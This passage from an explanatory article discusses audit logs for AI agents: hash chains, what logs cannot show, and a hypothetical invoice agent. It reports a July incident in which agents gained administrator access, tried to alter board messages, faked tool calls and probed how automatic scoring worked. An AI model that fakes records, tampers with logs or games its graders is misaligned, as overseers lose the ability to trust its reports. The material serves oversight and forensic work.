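The list covers an agent's decisions better than their consequences. It doesn't explicitly require the account number, the result of the payment, or an inventory of jobs and helpers. A company could therefore record all seven items and still be unable to clean up after an agent, although the draft separately recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain of a task, including the resulting actions.

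Precise times are useful too. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received had only approximate start and end times for each agent, so the investigators had to estimate when individual actions took place.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

The draft also requires records to be tamper-evident, so that any later alteration is detectable. It doesn't prescribe a method, but a common one is a hash chain like the one in AEX that links log entries instead of pieces of a model's answer. The hash of entry *i*, written *h*ᵢ, depends on both that entry and the previous hash.

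Suppose entry 57 records a payment of 1,840 euros and an intruder changes the amount to 184. The stored value of *h*₅₇ no longer matches the entry. If the intruder replaces *h*₅₇ as well, *h*₅₈ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

An intruder who controls the whole log can recompute every hash from entry 57 onwards and produce a consistent chain. To prevent this, the company regularly copies the latest hash to a system that the intruder can't change. If it does this once a minute, the intruder can rewrite at most the last 20 of an invoice agent's entries undetected. The company should store the number of entries with the hash, because a log with its last entries cut off is still a valid chain.

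Such a chain could have shown whether agents altered messages on the board during the July attack. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw no attempt succeed. They consider significant alteration unlikely but can't rule it out, partly because OpenAI copied the board only after agents had gained administrator access to the service.

### What a log cannot show

A hash chain protects the entries in a log but can't reveal events that were never logged. If the invoice agent pays through the bank's website instead of the payment tool, the tool's log will be intact but won't include the payment. The company can find the payment only by comparing the log with an independent record, such as the bank statement.

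Wijk and colleagues estimate that, even with OpenAI's cooperation, their transcripts covered a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board. Most transcripts had small gaps, and some agents had also communicated elsewhere.

An entry can also be false from the start, and a hash chain then preserves the falsehood. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents had deliberately faked tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, so the two accounts may refer to different records. The safest source for a log entry is the service that carried out the action, because the agent has no part in writing the entry.

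A log also cannot establish a model's actual reasons. It can include the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but this text is also output and may leave out what influenced the action, so investigators have to interpret it. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions to their test tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Both motives may have played a part. Wijk and colleagues also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent in the transcript.

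If the invoice agent pays a false account, the log can show that the agent read a particular email before the payment, but not that the email caused the payment. Replaying the run without the email can help determine the cause, but only if the company has kept the full context from the agent's 12-minute run.
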